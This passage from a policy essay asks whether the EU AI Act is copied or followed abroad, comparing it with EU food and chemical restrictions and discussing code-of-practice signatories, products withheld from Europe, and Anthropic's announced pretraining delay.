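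Peru has borrowed more from the EU. According to Bologa, its two AI laws echo the EU's, although analysts doubt that Peru can enforce them. Peru passed the first in July 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its own, so that law could only have drawn on a draft. A Brazilian bill from 2023 sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in December 2024, after industry got some of the high-risk rules weakened, and the lower house was still considering it in 2025. Canada's government introduced a bill on "high-impact" systems in 2022, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

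Norway is adopting the AI Act, as it does with most single-market law. Switzerland also depends on trade with the EU, but chose targeted changes to its existing laws. Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore have preferred guidance or lighter rules. Vietnam adopted a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk.

China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, before the AI Act entered into force. It may have taken ideas from EU drafts, but it did not wait for the EU to act first.

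Colorado's 2024 law resembles the AI Act more closely than any other American law does. It applies to "high-risk" AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and sets separate duties for the companies that develop a system and those that use it. Colorado's legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. The EU did the same with its own high-risk rules a year later.

California's law on the most capable models, signed in September 2025, looks more like parallel invention. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and New York adopted a similar law that December. The EU asks for much the same, but leading AI companies had been writing such frameworks since 2023. California's legislators had also passed a stricter bill in 2024, before the first draft of the EU's code of practice appeared, though the governor vetoed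 it. California's law applies above 10²⁶ training operations, a threshold from a 2023 order by President Biden and ten times the EU's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of state, foreign and company rules, describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", which fits these laws better than copying does.

US law may also have influenced the AI Act. California has required certain bots to identify themselves since 2019, two years before the Commission proposed a similar duty for chatbots.

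### Who signed the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to every provider. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. If it opts out of a chapter, it can't use the code to show that it meets the duties that chapter covers, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

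Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Most of the leading American developers accepted the European safety rules, at least on paper, six months after Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris. They had good reason to, since refusing would not have freed them from the law. Meta, which refused, still has to satisfy the AI Office, but must find its own way of showing that it complies.

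In September 2026 the same companies got an American alternative when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact that calls for independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Euronews contrasted the pact with the EU's approach in *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). Meta's signature suggests that it objects less to safety commitments in general than to the EU's version of them, though it may partly object to the copyright chapter, which has no equivalent in the safety-focused pact.

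### Are the safety documents used everywhere?

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks, then a report on each model the chapter covers. The developer sends both to the AI Office but has to publish only summaries, and only where that helps manage the risks. The public and other regulators may therefore never see much of what companies send the office.

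*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the code existed, and they did not write them for Europe alone. The companies seem to be using worldwide practices to meet a European duty more than extending European practices to the rest of the world.

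The EU could still make these practices harder to abandon. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever competition makes it inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Under the code, it has to record and explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office. If that discourages companies from weakening their frameworks, people outside Europe will benefit too, although the effect would be hard to see because the frameworks would stay the same.

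*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined AI companies' privacy policies for European influence. The companies still use the GDPR's terminology worldwide, but only Mistral, a French company, referred explicitly to the AI Act, and it did so in a supplementary document. This is good evidence of how far the GDPR has spread, but weaker evidence that the AI Act has not, because the Act's duties for models had applied for only a few months and mostly concern documents other than privacy policies.

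### Products withheld from Europe

Companies can also avoid a European rule by not selling the product in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The EU got 11% of them later than the United States did or not at all, and the UK 7%.

The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties for models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

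Few of the delays kept Europeans from using the best model available. The longest such delay was 71 days, during which people in the EU could not use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's website, although European developers could build it into their own products from the start. Meta held back about 26% of its releases, more than any of the other three companies. Delays have become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the EU got every publicly released model on time. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the larger barrier, since some new models are open only to selected organisations and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two.

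The GovAI figures cover models, not the assistants and other features that companies build with them. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* and Fortune (2025) list several well-known delays to both models and features.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, a chatbot | Arrived in March 2025, 18 months after its American launch | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in spring 2025, about five months late | Digital Markets Act |
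| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | Arrived in February 2025, more than two months late | No specific law |
| Llama 4, a family of Meta models | Withheld at its release in April 2025 | Data protection, Meta's reason for withholding earlier models |
| Siri AI | Apple announced in June 2026 that EU iPhones and iPads would not get it at launch | Digital Markets Act |
| Gemini Spark, a Google agent | Left out when Google expanded to over 160 countries in July 2026 | No reason given |

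The AI Act does not appear in the last column, but in November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked a delay at OpenAI to it. The firm also linked a delay at Apple to the Digital Markets Act and one at Meta to the GDPR. None of the AI Act's duties applied yet, so any delay it caused came from companies preparing for it.

A company's explanation for delaying a product in the EU may also be part of its negotiations with the regulator. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple said that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" would force it to let any assistant reach users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the law prohibits new products and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption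 (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Apple's chief executive and the technology commissioner, Virkkunen, discussed the matter on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). In September, the delayed feature was still not coming to the EU with Apple's new iPhone software.

Apple may be sincerely worried about privacy, but the rule also threatens its control over which assistant iPhone owners use. If disappointed customers blame the EU, Apple gains a bargaining advantage. The Commission has an interest in customers blaming Apple instead, so neither side's account settles how much the law itself prevented.

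Gemini Spark can use a subscriber's saved passwords and accounts to run errands on the web. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google also left out Britain, Switzerland and Nigeria. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act applies in those countries, so data protection law is a more likely reason for the exclusions. Google may have had several reasons, though, and it will soon have to let rival assistants on Android phones do what its own can.

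Withholding a product from Europe does not by itself cause leakage. Bologa warns that capital and talent may shift to more permissive countries, but nobody seems to have measured whether the AI Act has moved any. Europe had little frontier research to lose, because most of the largest developers were already training their models in the United States or China. The Act also exempts research before a product goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened several European offices since 2024, but many of the staff there sell to local customers, so the offices are weak evidence of where research would have grown without the Act.

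### Models, safety tests and features

If a European rule changes what goes into a model's training, making a separate version for Europe requires a second training run. The largest runs cost hundreds of millions of euros, while copying a finished model costs almost nothing.

When a separate European model would be too expensive, a developer may follow a mild EU rule worldwide, which is the Brussels effect, but a costlier rule can drive it out of the EU market. Suppose a developer earns €1 billion a year from a model, including €150 million in the EU. A separate European model would cost €200 million a year, more than the developer's entire EU revenue, so it can either sell a compliant model everywhere or leave the EU. Leaving would reduce its revenue to €850 million. If the rule makes the model slightly worse and cuts revenue by 10% everywhere, the developer would still earn €900 million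 by complying, so it complies worldwide. If the rule cuts revenue by 20%, complying would bring in only €800 million, so the developer leaves.

The AI Act requires few changes to how models are trained. The main exception is copyright. Under the Act, providers should respect European publishers' requests not to use their work, wherever the training takes place. Companies can deal with many other concerns more cheaply after training, by filtering a model's answers or, as Meta did with Llama 4, by using a licence that excludes Europeans.

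Safety tests are even harder to confine to one market. Once a developer has tested whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the result applies in every country where it sells the model. American regulators similarly used chemical test results that companies had produced for REACH. If a developer launches a model everywhere on the same day, as most did in early 2026, any test it must finish before the European launch also comes before the American one. But a developer that finds a problem could still add a safeguard only in Europe. That would make little sense for dangers such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, because an attack from outside Europe can harm Europeans too.

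A product feature is highly divisible, meaning that a company can easily offer it in one market and not in another. Google can turn Gemini Spark on or off according to where a subscriber lives, and it sells Europeans the same subscriptions at the same prices without it. Kellogg's likewise has two recipes for its cereal bars, so it can satisfy one market without changing what it sells in the other. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that much of the Digital Markets Act would have little effect abroad because companies could cheaply treat each jurisdiction differently, and Apple and Google have so far proved them right.

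### The dispute over a Brussels effect in AI

Sceptics give several reasons why so few governments have copied the Act. According to Bologa, the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo thinks it too complicated to copy, because it combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. She adds that the Act makes companies pay for compliance before they have sold anything, while Britain and Japan let them launch a product and correct it later. Many governments also expect more benefits than harm from AI, whereas nearly all agreed that privacy needed protection.

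Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, points to changes in the industry since the GDPR spread. Most countries then relied on a few American online services and were content to regulate them in the European way. Many governments now want their own AI models, trained in their national languages, and the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls. A government that hopes to build a national AI company has less reason to adopt rules that might slow it down.

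In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), the political scientist Ben Crum thinks the idea of one global rule-setter is wrong for a technology this uncertain. Crum expects regulators to try different approaches, watch each other's results and copy what works. The EU has already borrowed in this way. Its definition of an AI system closely follows one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and it adopted a threshold based on training computation shortly after Biden used one.

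The sceptics have been mostly right so far about foreign legislation. It is too early to tell whether they are right about companies, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and enforcement of the duties for models has barely started. Bologa herself notes that a serious AI accident could lead governments to look for a ready-made law, and the AI Act would be the most complete one available.

The most hopeful case for the EU's influence depends on the American states. As more states pass AI laws, companies may ask Congress for one national standard, and a demanding state law could become the model for it, as has happened with American environmental rules. But companies can also ask Congress for a weak standard that overrides the states, as the food industry did after Vermont required GMO labels. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court,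 and the White House pact of 2026 relies on self-regulation. Even if Congress adopted California's approach, the EU would deserve only part of the credit, because California and Brussels both started from frameworks that AI companies had written.

The EU can also try to negotiate common AI rules where market pressure has not produced them. In November 2026, officials in Brussels were considering a global AI deal now that the American midterm elections were over, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The United States and Britain had refused to sign an earlier attempt at common language, the statement on AI from the Paris summit in February 2025.

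Some critics do not want other countries to copy the Act. Crum describes an argument by the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu that the EU is trying to protect fundamental rights with a law designed for product safety. An engineer can estimate how often a lift will fail and how badly people will be hurt. Unfair treatment by a hiring program is much harder to quantify, particularly if each applicant suffers only a small disadvantage and the harm adds up over thousands of decisions. Private bodies also write the Act's technical standards, with little public involvement. A country that copied the Act might mainly create paperwork while believing it had protected its citizens' rights.

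The objection is strongest for countries with few regulators. The EU has courts, data protection authorities and discrimination law to cover some of what the AI Act misses, and it can amend the Act when a rule works badly. A country such as Peru may copy the Act's categories without having those protections, and would have to notice and correct the mistakes itself. A government might therefore do better to wait until it can see how the high-risk rules work in Europe, though the EU's delay in applying them has made that harder.

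## What the cases share, and where AI differs

Six of the seven food and chemical restrictions are still largely in place, some after three or four decades. The EU is loosening its restriction on gene-edited plants, the seventh. The AI Act is only two years old, and legislators have already postponed part of it. The table compares all eight on the four checks.

| Restriction | Still in force? | Exemptions, delays, weak enforcement | Leakage or return through imports | Copied elsewhere? |
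|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones in beef | Yes | Controls failed in Brazil | Little, since the ban covers imports | Hardly |
| GM crops | Yes for growing; import approvals resumed in 2004 | Small tolerance for unapproved traces in feed | Large GM soy imports, mostly not caused by the restriction; some research left | Partly, mainly labelling |
| Gene-edited plants | Until July 2028 for many plants | A whole category exempted | Not measured | No, competitors relaxed their rules first |
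| Food additives | Yes | Medicines may contain titanium dioxide | Not measured; firms kept a second recipe for America | Partly, by American states |
| REACH | Yes, but the EU dropped plans to strengthen it | Incomplete data, no registration of polymers | Likely in chrome plating | Yes, in South Korea, Turkey and others |
| Pesticides | Yes | Emergency permits, looser limits for some imports | Exports of banned products continue; shifts in farming not measured | Britain has agreed to follow EU rules |
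| Chlorine-washed chicken | Yes | None of importance | Little, since the ban covers imports | Britain kept it |
| AI Act | Yes, amended in 2026 | High-risk rules delayed, machinery mostly exempted | Not measured; some products withheld from Europe | Partly, in South Korea and Peru |

Where these restrictions weakened, it was mostly through exemptions, delays and poor enforcement, and seldom through outright repeal.

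### What the lasting restrictions have in common

Five features recur in the cases where the restriction lasted. Eight cases are too few to separate the features' effects, especially since several tend to occur together, but a counterexample can still show that a restriction can last without a particular feature.

Most of the restrictions that have lasted cover products that inspectors can test. Many gene-edited plants cannot be tested this way, and the EU is giving up its rules for them. But the hormone ban depends heavily on farm records abroad, and it stayed in place after some of Brazil's records were found to be unreliable.

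The availability of cheap substitutes explains how many exemptions a restriction has better than it explains whether the restriction lasts. Confectioners could use other dyes and ranchers could fatten cattle without hormones, so those bans needed few exemptions, whereas semiconductor makers may be allowed to keep using some PFAS for many years. But European growers also had a good substitute for gene-edited seed in ordinary seed, and the EU still relaxed its restriction on edited seed.

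European beef and poultry farmers gain from bans that keep out American competitors. The restrictions on GM crops lasted with little support from producers shielded from competition, although retailers came to support them. Few businesses defend the AI Act. Mistral, which might have hoped to benefit from rules that hamper its American rivals, asked for a delay.

EU voting rules favour whatever is already in place, so they slow repeal, but they don't prevent it once most governments want it. A minority of governments kept GM approvals frozen for years, and no government voted to admit washed chicken in 2008. But the same rules did not preserve the restriction on edited plants, and amending the AI Act took less than eight months from proposal to signature.

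Finally, none of the restrictions that lasted had a large and obvious cost for Europeans. The sanctions over hormones affected a tiny share of EU exports, and chemicals laws, including REACH, cost the industry less than 1% of its turnover. These cases therefore don't show whether the EU would have kept its rules at a much higher cost. The tariff threats of 2025 did not settle this either, because Washington seems not to have insisted that the EU repeal the food bans.

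### Are the famous cases typical?

Nearly everyone who compares European and American regulation uses hormones, GM crops and washed chicken as examples. Like the IRGC, *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) warns against generalising from such cases. The paper adds that readers accept these generalisations because they fit an existing belief that Europeans are cautious.

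In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid the problem by using the random sample that the IRGC cites. They merged lists from more than 200 sources into a catalogue of 2,878 risks, from workplace accidents to food poisoning, and drew 100 at random. Two researchers independently judged which side had the stricter rule for each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored a risk +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the evidence was unclear.

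The average across the 100 risks was close to zero. It moved 0.12 points towards Europe between the first five years and the last five, as if six of the risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. The shift was half as large when the researchers gave less weight to judgements they were unsure about.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of how long such differences last, although the study had a different aim. Apart from 12 risks with complicated histories, Europe started the period with stricter rules on 14 risks and stayed stricter throughout on 11 of them. The United States started with stricter rules on 21 and stayed stricter throughout on nine. In total, 20 of the 35 initial differences lasted the full 35 years.

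This is a respectable survival rate, and the other 15 are not all cases of erosion, because a difference can also disappear when the laxer side tightens its rules. However, the researchers compared laws as written and did not look at enforcement or the size of the gap, so a restriction full of exemptions could still count as having lasted. Some of the risks, such as crime and recreation, also have little to do with trade, so foreign competition put no pressure on those rules.

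The political scientist David Vogel argued that Europe replaced the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990. An essay in The Regulatory Review makes the same case, citing pesticides and car emissions as areas where American rules were likely to be stricter before then. Wiener and colleagues found such a reversal in only five of the 100 risks in their sample. Vogel replied that his argument concerned important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues then judged that business caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, and found that the five reversals made up only 6% of those.

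Vogel also suspected that the European shift would look larger if risks were weighted by importance. Wiener and colleagues answered that since 1990 the United States has regulated tobacco and fine-particle pollution, which both do enormous damage to health, more strictly than Europe has. This reply is weaker because the two examples come from case studies rather than their random sample.

If Europeans are not especially cautious in general, there must be a more specific reason the hormone ban has lasted so long, such as the farmers who benefit from it. It would also be unwise to expect the EU to keep its AI rules because Europeans are cautious by temperament. Americans keep restrictions for a long time too. The IRGC lists unpasteurised dairy products and food with toys hidden inside among the cases where American rules are stricter.

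Rules that the EU quietly dropped are also missing from these cases, which makes restrictions look more durable than they are. But the famous rules survived more determined opposition than most restrictions face. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Software at the border

Imported beef has to pass through a port, but a European can use a model on an American server without any official knowing. After Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, and downloads of VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 400%. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model at home.

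This difference matters less for large companies than for individuals. OpenAI and Google want paying European customers, and the Commission can fine them a share of their worldwide turnover. Food controls are also weaker than they seem when compared with controls on software. Inspectors sample a small fraction of shipments, and EU auditors found treated Brazilian beef only after people had eaten some of it.

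Training a leading model takes a large number of advanced chips, which come from a handful of suppliers and use a lot of electricity, so a government could find a large data centre more easily than a farmer's illegal implants. The EU has some power over the chip supply because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. But these controls would weaken if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

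### Military and economic stakes

Unlike hormone-treated beef, AI has military uses. Governments want it for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons, as well as for economic growth, so a country that abstains has to worry about both its security and its exporters.

Some people who want a pause in AI development are encouraged by the European campaign against GM crops. Like AI, those crops looked revolutionary and profitable. World sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto was worth more than $25 billion. Small groups of protesters got a lot of press coverage without the enormous crowds people associate with successful movements. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because activists destroyed crops and made the trials more expensive to guard.

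The question for AI is whether protests could bring about a pause in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Public opinion offers some evidence that they could. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 69% of American adults said they would support a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. However, fewer than 0.5% of Americans in another survey named AI as the country's most important political issue, so it is unclear how much people would do to bring about a pause.

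Mad cow disease also happened to help GM campaigners, and an AI accident, or even an unrelated scandal, might similarly help campaigners for AI restrictions. GM campaigners had allies in the Green parties, which sat in several European governments. In 2023 no governing party in a major AI power wanted a pause, although Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington by November 2026.

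Other conditions are worse for AI protesters. European supermarkets could drop GM soy at little cost because shoppers saw no benefit in it. Many people like using AI, and developers have been willing to lose money for years to build it, so a boycott would probably do less. National bans on GM crops also pushed the rest of the EU to tighten its rules, whereas the AI Act leaves national governments little room to set stricter ones. American states have more freedom, but a developer could avoid a state ban on training by moving to another state.

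The GM campaign is good evidence that a profitable technology can lose political support within about three years. It is much weaker evidence that a pause would work, since Monsanto kept developing GM crops in America after losing most of its European seed market.

Nuclear power comes closer to AI in its economic importance. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. But American utilities started no new reactors between 1978 and 2013, as regulation tightened and costs rose, and nuclear power's share of electricity stayed at about 20%. Other countries kept building reactors, but innovation did not simply move abroad. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, is based on one that Americans ran in the 1960s.

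A rich country can restrain an important technology for decades, and its competitors may not take over the research immediately. But the United States kept its nuclear weapons throughout, and coal and gas plants could produce the same electricity. An army that gave up AI might have no substitute for it.

### A cost that grows every year

The hormone dispute still concerns the same six substances as in the 1980s, so European farmers give up roughly the same advantage each year. A country or company that abstains from AI may give up more each year, because AI systems keep improving.

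Two hypothetical restrictions each cost €100 million in the first year, roughly as much as the sanctions over hormones. One keeps costing €100 million a year, while the other's cost doubles annually. In year *n*, the growing restriction costs €100 million × 2^(*n*−1), bringing its total cost to €100 million × (2^*n* − 1).

| Year | Constant: cost that year | Constant: total so far | Doubling: cost that year | Doubling: total so far |
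|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 million | €100 million | €100 million | €100 million |
| 5 | €100 million | €500 million | €1.6 billion | €3.1 billion |
| 10 | €100 million | €1 billion | €51.2 billion | €102.3 billion |
| 15 | €100 million | €1.5 billion | €1.6 trillion | €3.3 trillion |

If voters will accept a cost of up to €10 billion a year, they can keep the restriction with a constant cost for ever, but they will give up the one with a growing cost in its eighth year, when it costs €12.8 billion. Even if the first year cost only €10 million, that restriction would last just three years longer. Legislators who foresee the rising cost may also give it up well before the eighth year, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The survival of the hormone ban is therefore weak evidence about a restriction whose cost grows like this.

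Nobody knows whether the annual cost of abstaining from AI would double each year, but it could not do so for long. At that rate, it would reach €26 trillion by year 19, more than the EU's annual output.

It also matters who abstains, because users can catch up more easily than developers. A hospital that waits five years for a safer diagnostic system can then buy the latest one, just as a farmer who has never planted GM maize can order this year's seed. A developer that stopped work for five years would find it harder to catch up, because its staff and customers may have gone to competitors. The AI Act mostly restricts selling and using AI, so in this respect it is closer to the food rules than a ban on development would be.

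AI's dangers may also grow along with its benefits. If a restriction costs twice as much as it did last year but also prevents twice as much harm, it is as justified as before, and repealing it because of the higher cost would be a mistake. Legislators might still repeal it, because lost sales are easier to show than prevented accidents.

### Restricting sale and restricting development

Like the hormone ban, parts of the AI Act protect Europeans whatever other countries allow. If employers in Lyon are not allowed to use an unfair hiring program, applicants there are protected from it even if every employer in Chicago uses it.

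A ban on developing dangerous AI protects people much less if the danger can cross borders. Someone could use a model built in California or Beijing to attack a European power grid or to make a pathogen that spreads everywhere. If ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a global disaster, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If one developer stops and the other nine continue as before, the chance falls to 8.6%. The country that stopped it has given up that developer's work and still faces about nine-tenths of the risk. The country could end up worse off if the developer's staff then join less careful competitors.

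In practice, though, some developers matter more than others. If the leading developer stops, others that had been copying its methods may slow down too, and the risk could fall by much more than a tenth. A US restriction might have this effect, but the EU has few leading developers to stop.

Amodei relies on a related effect when he argues that a careful company can pull its competitors towards safer practices. He admits that the pull is stronger when the company is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that holds back for too long may therefore lose some of the influence that made its restraint useful to others.

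A restriction can also become the basis for an agreement, as the EU's restriction on the chemical PFOA did. Lifland hopes for something similar with AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. But PFOA was an easier case because its main Western producers had already agreed to phase it out, whereas governments and their rivals still want advanced AI.

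### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Lotz, the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

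Using its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay to an Anthropic training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland and his colleagues think this is slightly too low. By that estimate, more than 90% of the delay would have no effect on when those capabilities arrive, probably in large part because Anthropic's other research would continue while the training run waits.

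Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable AI. The forecasters estimate that if this practice continued throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The forecasters' model estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a short restriction on how developers use each new model can delay automation more than a longer pause in a single training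 run.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's proposed 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer is like slowing to 85. Amodei described the waiting period as only a small first step.

Amodei and the forecasters could both be right about the six weeks. The delay may set Anthropic back considerably in its race with OpenAI and Google while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The hormone ban, by contrast, did the EU little harm and gave its consumers most of the protection it could offer.

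The balance would improve if other companies did the same, because Anthropic would lose less ground and the whole field would slow down more. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed Amodei's September essay calling for slower progress. But a company gives up far less by endorsing an essay than by postponing its next model.
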